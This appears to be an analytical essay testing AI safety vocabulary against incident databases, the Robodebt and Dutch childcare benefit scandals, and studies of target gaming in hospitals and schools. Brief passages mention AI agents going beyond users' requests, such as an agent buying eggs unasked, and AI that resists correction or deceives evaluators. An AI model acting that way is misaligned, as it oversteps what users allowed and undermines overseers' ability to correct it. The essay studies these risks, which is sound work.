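Raji and Dobbe's main example of a negative side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' anonymized records, and two researchers showed how to identify people in the data. Subscribers sued in 2009, and Netflix cancelled a second contest the following year. The term fits insofar as a contest judged on accuracy gives no weight to privacy, but no AI system leaked the data. Netflix stood to gain from a contest that put its subscribers at risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed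 down if American law didn't protect video records unusually strongly. They also count the harms of making AI as side effects, including the energy used and the poorly paid work of labeling disturbing images.

A defender of the 2016 list could call this case unfair, because the list covers only accidents and Netflix ran its contest on purpose. That objection is correct, but it means the list also excludes an agency head who is content to let unfinished claims vanish.

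The third case is the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. The developers couldn't get patient records because of privacy law, so they based Watson's advice on official guidelines and published studies. Raji and Dobbe treat this reliance on a proxy as a problem of scalable oversight. The advice was often too general to help, and the project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients. The use of a proxy explains the poor advice but not why the hospital kept paying for the tool, and the official review that Raji and Dobbe cite examined procurement procedures.

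This is the weakest of their cases. To show the danger, they describe a cancer drug that changed lung cancer guidelines in 2018. Only four of the 55 patients with results had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's recommendations. But they also cite a 2017 article reporting that M. D. Anderson had broken with Watson, so the drug can't have contributed to the failure there. The episode was also an expensive disappointment rather than an accident, because the doctors' distrust acted as a safeguard and none of them relied on the tool.

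### What four cases can establish

The Uber crash is enough to show that a vocabulary can miss an important cause, but we can't tell from four examples how often this happens. Even if four accidents drawn at random all had a major cause that the safety terms missed, the true share of such accidents could be as low as 47%, because a share that low would still produce this result about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Raji and Dobbe didn't draw theirs at random. They searched for cases that fitted the definitions, and two of their four had already been through an official investigation, which tends to uncover organisational causes. Their remark that reports "hardly ever" attribute such failures to a technical malfunction goes well beyond this evidence.

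The paper is presented as an initial investigation for a workshop, and it cites nothing later than 2020. Its list of terms omits reward hacking, the problem that best matches what happened to the veterans' claims. The paper also doesn't compare its vocabulary with any other. Every short list of terms leaves something out, so a fair test would give the same accident reports to groups using different vocabularies and count how many of the investigators' findings each group could describe.

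### A rival from system safety

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, supply a possible competitor. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. Kroll and colleagues argue that a model can score well and still be part of a dangerous system. From disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they draw six lessons that they think AI developers haven't learned:

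- Organisations underestimate risks, often because knowledge of them is scattered.
- Growth, profit and deadlines reward people for neglecting safety.
- Constant rushing eats up safety margins.
- Staff learn to keep bad news to themselves.
- Parts that each work correctly can combine into a system that fails.
- Designers and managers push responsibility down to operators and users.

Kroll and colleagues explain the Uber crash differently in their sixth lesson. They call the safety driver, who was charged with negligent homicide, a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. People who only watch a machine become complacent, so the job was badly designed. Starting from the crumple zone instead of absent supervision changes an investigator's question from what the operator was doing to who thought a passive observer would be an adequate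 backup.

The six lessons also fit the British asylum offices better than the 2016 list does. The lesson about rushing covers the hurried recruitment and training, and the plan to rename unsatisfactory decisions is a good example of an organisation that dislikes bad news.

Safety terms are better at explaining how a failure happens, and some of the best examples are in Kroll and colleagues' own paper. A stress test by staff at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after losses tied to rising rates. Kroll and colleagues classify this as a case of bad news, but it also closely resembles the cleaning robot that shuts its eyes. Boeing argued that a subsystem was safe in the 737 MAX because it had worked in a military tanker, where conditions were different.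 Kroll and colleagues blame incentives. An AI researcher would also call this distributional shift, and would know to ask what had changed between the two aircraft.

The two vocabularies are more compatible than they first appear, because one describes how a failure happens and the other describes why an organisation lets it happen. Kroll and colleagues would be less generous, since they reject questions about existential risk from AI, particularly where these distract from real systems. Their own evidence is also limited, because they picked their examples from famous failures. Many organisations rush constantly and never have a disaster, and without studying some of them, nobody can say how much rushing adds to the danger.

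### Counting causes

Larger samples come from public databases of AI incidents. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, collect cases mainly from news reports, and researchers then sort the cases by cause. The largest recent study of this kind, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coded 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each a single primary failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents involving AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives an automatic coding of 988 incidents of all kinds.

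| Sample | Wrong objective | Unreliable model | Misuse | Oversight, organisation or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988 incidents of all kinds | under 1% | 26% | 29% | about 4% at most |
| 499 with generative AI | no category | 24% | 40% | no category |
| 1,331 involving children | none reported | 15% | 22% | 59% |
| 695 with AI agents | 38% went beyond the user's request | no category | no category | 22% had an error that nobody caught in time |

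The columns match only roughly, and incidents with generative AI or agents can count under several causes. But the differences between children's accidents and everyone else's could hardly explain why the share of organisational causes ranges from 4% to 59%. Much of the gap must come from differences in the categories. Jiao and colleagues had a large group of codes for how people deploy and govern AI, while the automatic coding sorts mostly by type of harm.

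Sorting by harm also makes wrong objectives look rare. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that used patients' past medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because Black patients in the US had cost less to treat for equivalent conditions, the program underestimated their needs. A coder could reasonably file this under discrimination, which would leave the faulty objective out of the count. News reports also seldom reveal what a system was optimising. Human annotators have coded technical causes for part of the AI Incident Database. Its *GMF* page lists generalisation failure first, with 68 incidents, and none of the five most common causes concerns the objective.

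The single-cause rule that Jiao and colleagues used creates other distortions. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded an unreliable model, although they thought the procedure that followed the alarm had made an ordinary error serious. But when Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, they recorded a breach of the norms of the setting. A safety researcher might have said that the model did something its designers didn't want. Inadequate oversight, which was prominent in the two car crashes, can account for at most eight of the 1,331 incidents. Two coders working independently agreed only moderately on the failures, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues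 call these results provisional.

The figures for misuse are more consistent, and they raise a different problem for the 2016 list, which is about accidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents in the AI Incident Database and 57% of those from 2025, mostly through fraud, scams and similar targeted manipulation. When someone fakes an executive's voice to steal money, the tool does what its user intends, so the harm is not an accident.

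The agent incidents look more familiar to a safety researcher. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues identified twelve kinds of failure and found all twelve both when users took part in every step and when the system worked largely alone. This offers some support for transfer, since similar failures occurred at both levels of autonomy. But they built their categories from both groups together, and they warn against treating the overlap as a fact about agents.

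### Which failures reach the databases

We can't treat these percentages as the chance that a system will fail in a given way, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. Suppose AI is involved in 1,000 deepfake scams and 1,000 wrong decisions about benefits. If journalists report 20% of the scams and 1% of the wrong decisions, a database of their reports will hold 200 scams and ten wrong decisions, and scams will seem to make up 95% of the cases instead of half.

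Li and colleagues expect sensational cases to be over-reported and faults in design or testing to be under-reported, partly because companies have little reason to publish these faults. Both databases they used also define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over months tends not to appear. The veterans' unfinished claims, which were discovered only through an audit, would have been unlikely to appear in such a database.

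*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of sources can change a result. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of failures, attacks and security weaknesses involving AI agents. In the main group they analysed, 24% had caused real harm. When they excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the figure rose to 40%. Security researchers publish many weaknesses that nobody has exploited, so the 24% figure depends heavily on how many they publish.

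*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies know much more than outsiders about their own systems, but outsiders can't study reports that stay inside the company. Pittaras and McGregor accept in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an incident. Aviation has long had compulsory reporting that includes analysis of the causes. AI has had no general equivalent, though the European Union's AI Act now requires some developers to report serious incidents.

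Somebody classifying the Uber crash from early news coverage would have recorded the cause as software that failed to identify a pedestrian. The NTSB investigation revealed that managers also rarely checked on their operators, but most AI incidents never get such an investigation. A low count of organisational causes may therefore mean only that nobody investigated the organisations.

The three collections can also miss failures in benefits offices. Kumar and colleagues deliberately exclude conventional classifiers that decide who is eligible for something, Li and colleagues cover only generative AI, and Wang and colleagues cover only agents. A program with fixed rules could wrongly stop thousands of people's payments without appearing in any of the three.

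## What inquiries into automated welfare decisions found

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program of this kind, applied a fixed rule and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who didn't owe it. Unlike most entries in an incident database, it led to an inquiry that could force the government to hand over its papers. That inquiry, a Royal Commission, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down a government, also led to a parliamentary inquiry. The findings of these inquiries are a fairer test of AI safety vocabulary than cases chosen to fit it, because the investigators weren't trying to illustrate AI safety problems.

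### A year's income divided by 26

In Australia, the benefit a person receives depends on what they earn in each fortnight, and recipients report that figure to Centrelink, which belonged to the Department of Human Services. The tax office holds a total for the year. Robodebt compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method step by step:

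1. The program took a person's income from employment for a whole tax year.
2. It spread that income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported, and invited them to prove otherwise.
5. If they didn't, it demanded repayment of the benefits it thought it had overpaid.

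Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. The program spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it records A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With earnings of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$150, so the program calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights and claims back A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

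Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It fails for casual workers and people between jobs, who are especially likely to need benefits. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it also fails for many students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. In his report for the Royal Commission, he found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

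Centrelink had compared these records before Robodebt, but its caseworkers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They checked the figures and contacted the recipient or the employer, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. Robodebt dropped these checks and left recipients to find the right figures themselves. They could need payslips from an employer they had left years earlier, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

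The invitation to prove otherwise was therefore the main protection against mistakes, and it worked badly. Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that the department sent letters to whatever address it had on file, and that the letters gave neither a telephone number nor the period of the supposed overpayment. If nobody replied after several notices, the department treated the debt as accepted. People who reached the website found a long legal text with a "Next" button at the bottom. By clicking it, they admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay.

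In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, partly by taking it from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach also wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

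### The warnings

The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy, while Human Services made the payments. In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at Social Services warned that benefits were legally based on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so averaging might not comply with the law. According to policy advice from the same time, debts calculated by averaging might also be wrong. In February 2015, ministers were told in a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on the scheme.

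By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach wouldn't change how the government assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

More warnings followed once the scheme was running. Moynihan reports that compliance officers raised problems with their managers in early 2016, and that the Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme that December. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many cases. According to JURIST (2023), the Royal Commission heard that the law firm Clayton Utz had concluded in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but that Social Services never acted on it. The consultancy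 PwC also found many flaws and drafted a report, but the department reportedly replied that it no longer needed one.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had the best chance to stop the scheme, but concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The Royal Commission later found that a senior official at Social Services had kept quiet about the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January. When the department did hand over the advice, it falsely claimed that the advice concerned an earlier version of the scheme, and withheld the instructions that would have shown otherwise.

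Robodebt ran for another two and a half years, until November 2019. It ended after a university student and another applicant challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

### Findings and compensation

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that averaging was flawed from the outset, often produced inaccurate results, and broke the Social Security Act. The commission traced much of the pressure on officials to the government's demand for savings and to Morrison's image of himself as a "welfare cop". It found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the advice about legislation had suddenly reversed.

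The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026 that body found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that an official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It didn't refer the two officials for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

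In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging, according to APRA (2024), and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents. Lawyers for the recipients used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million more. Most people who had repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss, and anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

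Only people who registered can receive compensation from the new settlement. About 116,000 had registered, so about three-quarters or more of those with false debts will get nothing from it. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Like the scheme, the compensation has the weakness of depending on people to answer an official notice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

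The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. For years, if parents couldn't show that they had paid their full share, the office reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The office advances €10,000, and the parents should add €2,000 but pay only €1,500. If the office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the €11,500 actually paid, the parents would have had to return about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to return the full €10,000. Parents whom officials considered fraudulent also lost the right to a payment plan based on their means.

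A computer model helped choose which applications officials would check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as one of the model's risk indicators. The office also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) reports that once a person was on the list, risk models flagged any signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

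In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed tax officials, ministers, the lawmakers who had left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts that had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis had already recommended hardship clauses for automated administration. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

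Redress is still under way. By 2026 the government had completed nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases, according to the progress letter *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), published by 1848.nl. Parents can also claim further damages. One foundation that handles these claims settles about 300 a month, but it would need to settle at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Thousands of objections are pending, and the budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In October the cabinet proposed a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*,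 2026). The cost of redress may also rise because in November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

After years of demanding too much proof that parents were innocent, the government has apparently accepted too little proof that they were harmed when compensating them. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, as NL Times reported in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each received €30,000 or more, and senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).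 That would come to at least €600 million, and the mistakes also delayed help for real victims. Given the monthly target of 675 settlements and what happened at the veterans' agency, somebody ought to check a sample of the settlements.

### Did the programs do what their designers wanted?

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) explains that people design an ordinary algorithm as a set of rules, and that Robodebt's was simple enough for its harms to be entirely predictable. Nobody had trained it on anything, and like the Dutch program for speeding fines, it had no reward to hack. Shortly before the Royal Commission reported, a commentary in the Australian news outlet Crikey called Robodebt "an example of what can go wrong when AI ambitions are misaligned" and urged governments to invest in alignment. The commentary wrongly described Robodebt as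 a trained program that the tax office used, when Human Services ran it.

An alignment researcher could still point out that the average was a bad proxy. But Goodhart's law, which describes proxies distorted by pressure, doesn't explain why. The average was already wrong on the day the scheme began, and recipients didn't rearrange their earnings to deceive the program.

Goodhart's law is more useful for understanding how officials judged the scheme. Moynihan writes that they measured success by gross savings and ignored accuracy. By that measure, the woman's false debt of A$5,850 counts as much as a real debt of the same size. It may even be cheaper to collect if she is too frightened to argue. Net savings would have looked worse, since the Queensland researchers found that the scheme brought no financial gain, and Murray and colleagues put its eventual cost at A$565 million.

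Safety researchers also worry that a capable AI might resist correction or deceive the people who evaluate it. In the Robodebt case, officials did these things, hiding legal advice from the Ombudsman and carrying on after defeats at the tribunal. The program itself could only divide and compare numbers, and the department had no trouble pausing it in January 2017.

Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher, thought Robodebt did what its designers intended. He wrote that the technology worked very effectively, but "it was asked to do something daft" (quoted in University of Adelaide, *A failure of artificial intelligence*, 2021). He is right about the program, because a version that matched its designers' intentions more closely would have sent the same letters.

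We can look for a gap by asking whether the people in charge would have been surprised by the woman's debt. Some might have been in 2015, although the department had heard that such debts could be wrong. By 2017 newspapers had reported many similar cases, so surprise was no longer plausible. In the title of *Debt by design*, Whiteford (2021) asks whether the scheme was a fiasco or "something worse", and the Royal Commission's evidence about the later years supports "something worse".

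The department departed from what both Parliament and Cabinet had approved. Parliament had passed a law based on actual fortnightly income, and the proposal Cabinet approved promised no change in how the government assessed income. Economists would recognise this as an agent keeping information from its principal, and one could also call it misalignment, but the remedy is a Cabinet paper that describes the proposal honestly. A current language model might have noticed that the Act required fortnightly figures, but officials who disregarded their lawyers probably wouldn't have listened to a model.

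Korinek and Balwit describe social alignment, in which a system serves everyone it affects. Robodebt was plainly misaligned by that definition, but so is every cruel or unlawful policy, including those that clerks carry out by hand. Calling a policy misaligned in this sense is a judgment about its outcome and doesn't help an investigator decide where to look.

The Dutch risk models departed from what officials wanted. They were meant to flag the applications most likely to be wrong, but to some extent they flagged people whom the office already suspected. The use of nationality was not such a departure, because staff had chosen that indicator themselves. The all-or-nothing rule had nothing to do with the models, and officials applied it much as the courts then understood the law.

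### Tracing control through the tax office

Enbergs and colleagues analysed the Dutch case with systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), a system safety method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts first list the losses to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls whom, by what orders, and what information comes back. For each order, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or let it run too long. Finally, they look for possible causes, such as a controller's mistaken belief about the situation.

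Using this method, Enbergs and colleagues identified three problems in the tax office that engineers already knew from other fields. The first was uncoordinated control. Several divisions could add and change risk signals in a central database, each following its own procedures. A caseworker looking at a signal often couldn't tell who had entered it, changed it or acted on it, and data quality deteriorated.

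The office also created a runaway feedback loop. Until 2019 it used data from the monitoring list to train and test the risk models, which then sent more of the listed people's files to caseworkers. Suppose 1,000 parents are on the list and another 1,000 aren't, and 50 in each group have made serious errors. Officials check everyone on the list but only a tenth of the others. In the files they check, they find every serious error but also wrongly record 4% of the correct files as suspicious. They will record 88 cases among the listed parents and about nine among the others. A model trained on these records will treat listed parents as ten times as risky, although serious errors are equally common in both groups. Großmann's example of police patrols works in the same way.

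The remaining problem was a misunderstood tick box labelled "1x1". Staff ticked it when someone had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, to show that the case needed further assessment. Debt collectors at a national centre had received the wrong explanation and thought it meant proven fraud, so people lost their right to a personal payment plan. A sentence in a manual might have prevented this misunderstanding, which Enbergs and colleagues call "mental model misalignment". The problem is unrelated to AI alignment.

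These findings are specific, and each suggests something to fix. But the analysis is brief, and its facts about the list and the tick box come from an investigation that PwC published in 2021. Enbergs and colleagues say their results demonstrate the method's effectiveness, but they applied it to a famous scandal after the event and didn't compare it with another method. They also concentrated on the tax office's core processes, so the three problems don't include the lawmakers and judges whom the parliamentary committee blamed, although an STPA diagram can include legislatures and courts.

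STPA would have been useful to Robodebt's designers. The most consequential order in the scheme was the demand for repayment. An analyst would have asked when that demand would be dangerous, and found that it was whenever a person had earned less than the average in a fortnight on benefits. The analyst would then have asked how the department would find out. Only the recipient could tell it, and the recipient might have moved house, thrown away the payslips or been too ill to open the letter. Getting this far requires no knowledge of law or AI. According to the Queensland researchers, the risk plan that officials wrote mentioned only the danger of having too few resources.

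The method describes dishonesty less well. An STPA diagram would show the concealment of legal advice from the Ombudsman as missing or false feedback, much like a broken sensor. But unlike a sensor, an official who lies to an investigator will probably find a way around the repair.

### What the lawyers could already name

The Act required the government to use people's actual income in each fortnight, so a debt calculated from averages alone had no legal basis. The government should also have established that a debt existed before collecting it. Robodebt instead required people to disprove the debt, so false debts stood when they didn't reply.

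Lawyers can also explain how the government kept losing cases without having to stop. Suppose one person in a thousand appeals and every one of them wins. If the department cancels those debts and changes nothing else, it gives up 0.1% of the money and keeps using a method that loses every appeal. In an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, accused the government of "gaming" administrative and judicial review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings and that officials tell senior staff about them. It also recommended that departments finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't.

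The law also makes finer distinctions about intent than alignment does. Misfeasance in public office, the claim behind the larger Australian settlement, requires that an official acted unlawfully and either knew it or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was so. The official must also have intended harm, known it was likely, or been reckless about it. Beach thought this difficult to prove against individuals, though he considered the case stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known. Because the case settled, nobody had to prove it. These distinctions suit Robodebt, where the same officials could have gone from carelessness to recklessness to knowledge while the program stayed much the same.

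| Cause | Vocabulary that names it |
|---|---|
| Robodebt used average income in place of actual income | Alignment (a bad proxy) and law (a breach of the Act) |
| Officials judged Robodebt by gross savings | Alignment (Goodhart's law) |
| Recipients had to disprove their debts | Law (a reversed burden of proof) |
| Tribunal rulings didn't change the scheme | System safety (feedback without effect) and administration (failed review) |
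| Officials misled Cabinet's advisers and the Ombudsman | Law (corrupt conduct) |
| Data from the Dutch suspicion list trained the risk models | System safety (a runaway loop) and alignment (poorly chosen training data) |
| Dutch divisions handled risk signals differently | System safety (uncoordinated control) |
| Debt collectors misread the "1x1" mark | System safety (a mistaken mental model) |
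| A small shortfall could cost Dutch parents a year's benefit | Law (a disproportionate penalty) |

Alignment terms describe some of these causes, but they add little to the inquiries' plain-language findings. They are most useful for separating the two measures in Robodebt, average income and gross savings. Replacing average income with payslips would have corrected the debts, but officials under pressure to produce gross savings would still have had a reason to look for another shortcut.

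The lawyers also have the best claim to have predicted the failure. In late 2014, several months before the scheme started, they compared the proposed calculation with the Act and identified the fault in writing. A safety researcher's warning that proxies often fail would have been correct but much less specific. The lawyers' advice didn't help the recipients, because Cabinet never saw it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that any Cabinet proposal state whether it needs new legislation and include the legal advice on that question. This requirement would have made the March 2015 switch much harder to hide.

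The commission also called for clear ways to appeal automated decisions, publication of the algorithms, and a body to audit them. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations in full or in principle. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural reasons why governments build such schemes. An audit body could have told ministers in 2016 that the debts were wrong, but their own staff, a national charity and a tribunal were already telling the government much the same thing.

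## Measured effects of targets and proxies

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries can't show how often targets do harm or whether some do good. To find out, researchers have to compare an organisation that has a target with a similar one that doesn't, or with an estimate of what would have happened without the target. The theorem on incomplete objectives suggests that people will game a measure more as the pressure on it grows, and that whatever the measure leaves out will get worse. Researchers have found both effects, but not everywhere, and one much-criticised target appears to have saved lives.

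### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the Department of Health began giving every health service organisation in England a yearly star rating, based largely on a few key targets. Managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list was reported to have waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had such a regime.

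But hospitals and ambulance services supplied much of the data themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. Officially, 96% of emergency patients got through the emergency department within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. Bevan and Hood gathered signs of gaming from inspections, surveys of doctors and a parliamentary report. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target for how long patients could wait for a bed. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

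The eye clinic did what the theory predicts, but Bevan and Hood relied on problems that had already come to light, so their cases can't establish whether the regime did more harm than good. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated the regime's average effect by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999. England then cut its maximum wait for a planned admission in steps from 18 months to six and punished hospitals that missed it, while Scotland made smaller changes and imposed no comparable penalties. Comparing how waits changed in the two countries removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally.

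Measured this way, the English targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by considerably more. Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists by removing some patients and suspending others, which stopped the count of their waiting time. But hospitals also treated more planned cases, and Propper and colleagues found no reduction in emergency care and no decline in quality.

This finding is compatible with the blindness at the eye clinic, because a national average can hide harm to a few dozen people. It also suggests that the damage wasn't more widespread because hospitals did more work in total, so they didn't have to take all the extra effort from something else. The imaginary office with idle staff improved for the same reason when its managers first rewarded closures.

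The four-hour emergency target is the best example of a target that improved something it didn't measure. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Every department had the target, so they had no comparison group. They used a spike in the data instead. Far more patients left just before the four-hour mark than just after it, and data from a large American hospital have no such spike. Their method works roughly like this:

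1. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well away from four hours, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the target.
2. From the gap between the curve and the real numbers, they worked out how many patients the target had moved forward.
3. They made similar estimates for deaths, admissions and tests, allowing for the fact that patients with long waits differ from patients with short ones.
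4. They attributed the remaining difference to the target.

The study found that the target shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes on average and reduced their deaths by 14% within 30 days and by 3% within a year. The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, in some cases apparently just to meet the target, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

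Deaths fell most in the patient groups whose waits fell most, but didn't fall further in groups with more extra admissions. This suggests that shorter waits saved lives, although the researchers caution on VoxEU that the comparison between groups isn't causal. The main estimate also assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of everyone who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. They looked similar in age and other recorded characteristics, but doctors may notice things that aren't recorded.

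The target probably worked because, for someone who needs rapid treatment, a short wait is part of good care as well as a sign of it, so improving the number helps the patient. Taking an unfinished claim off a list, as the veterans' agency did, does nothing for the veteran. Waiting times in emergency departments also seem to have been hard to falsify by then. When staff invent times, some final digits usually appear too often, and Gruber and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that less than 1% of the records were wrong. A decade earlier, by contrast, inspectors had found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Before adopting a target, a department could ask whether a better number would itself help anyone, and how easily staff could produce one without doing the work.

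### Does gaming grow with pressure?

In 1996, new leaders of Chicago's public schools raised the stakes of a yearly multiple-choice test. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the school went on probation, and its staff could eventually lose their jobs. Pupils in certain grades also needed a minimum score to move up. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) examined every answer given by pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000 to look for teachers or administrators who had altered the answer sheets.

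They looked for classes with two unusual features: a jump in scores that mostly disappeared the next year, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same block of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. An honest class can have both by chance. Suppose that, without cheating, 5% of 10,000 classes would have each feature, and having one wouldn't make the other more likely. Then about 25 classes would have both (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If 135 classes actually have both, somebody probably cheated in about 110 of them, or 1.1% of all the classes.

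Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. Under their strictest definition, the rate on any single subject test was about 1.1%. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the rate rose by 0.43 percentage points in response to the probation policy and by about 0.65 in response to the promotion rule. Classes one standard deviation above average were at little risk from either policy, and their rate didn't change significantly. Before the reforms, cheating teachers tended to favour stronger pupils, but afterwards they shifted towards weaker ones, whose results now mattered more.

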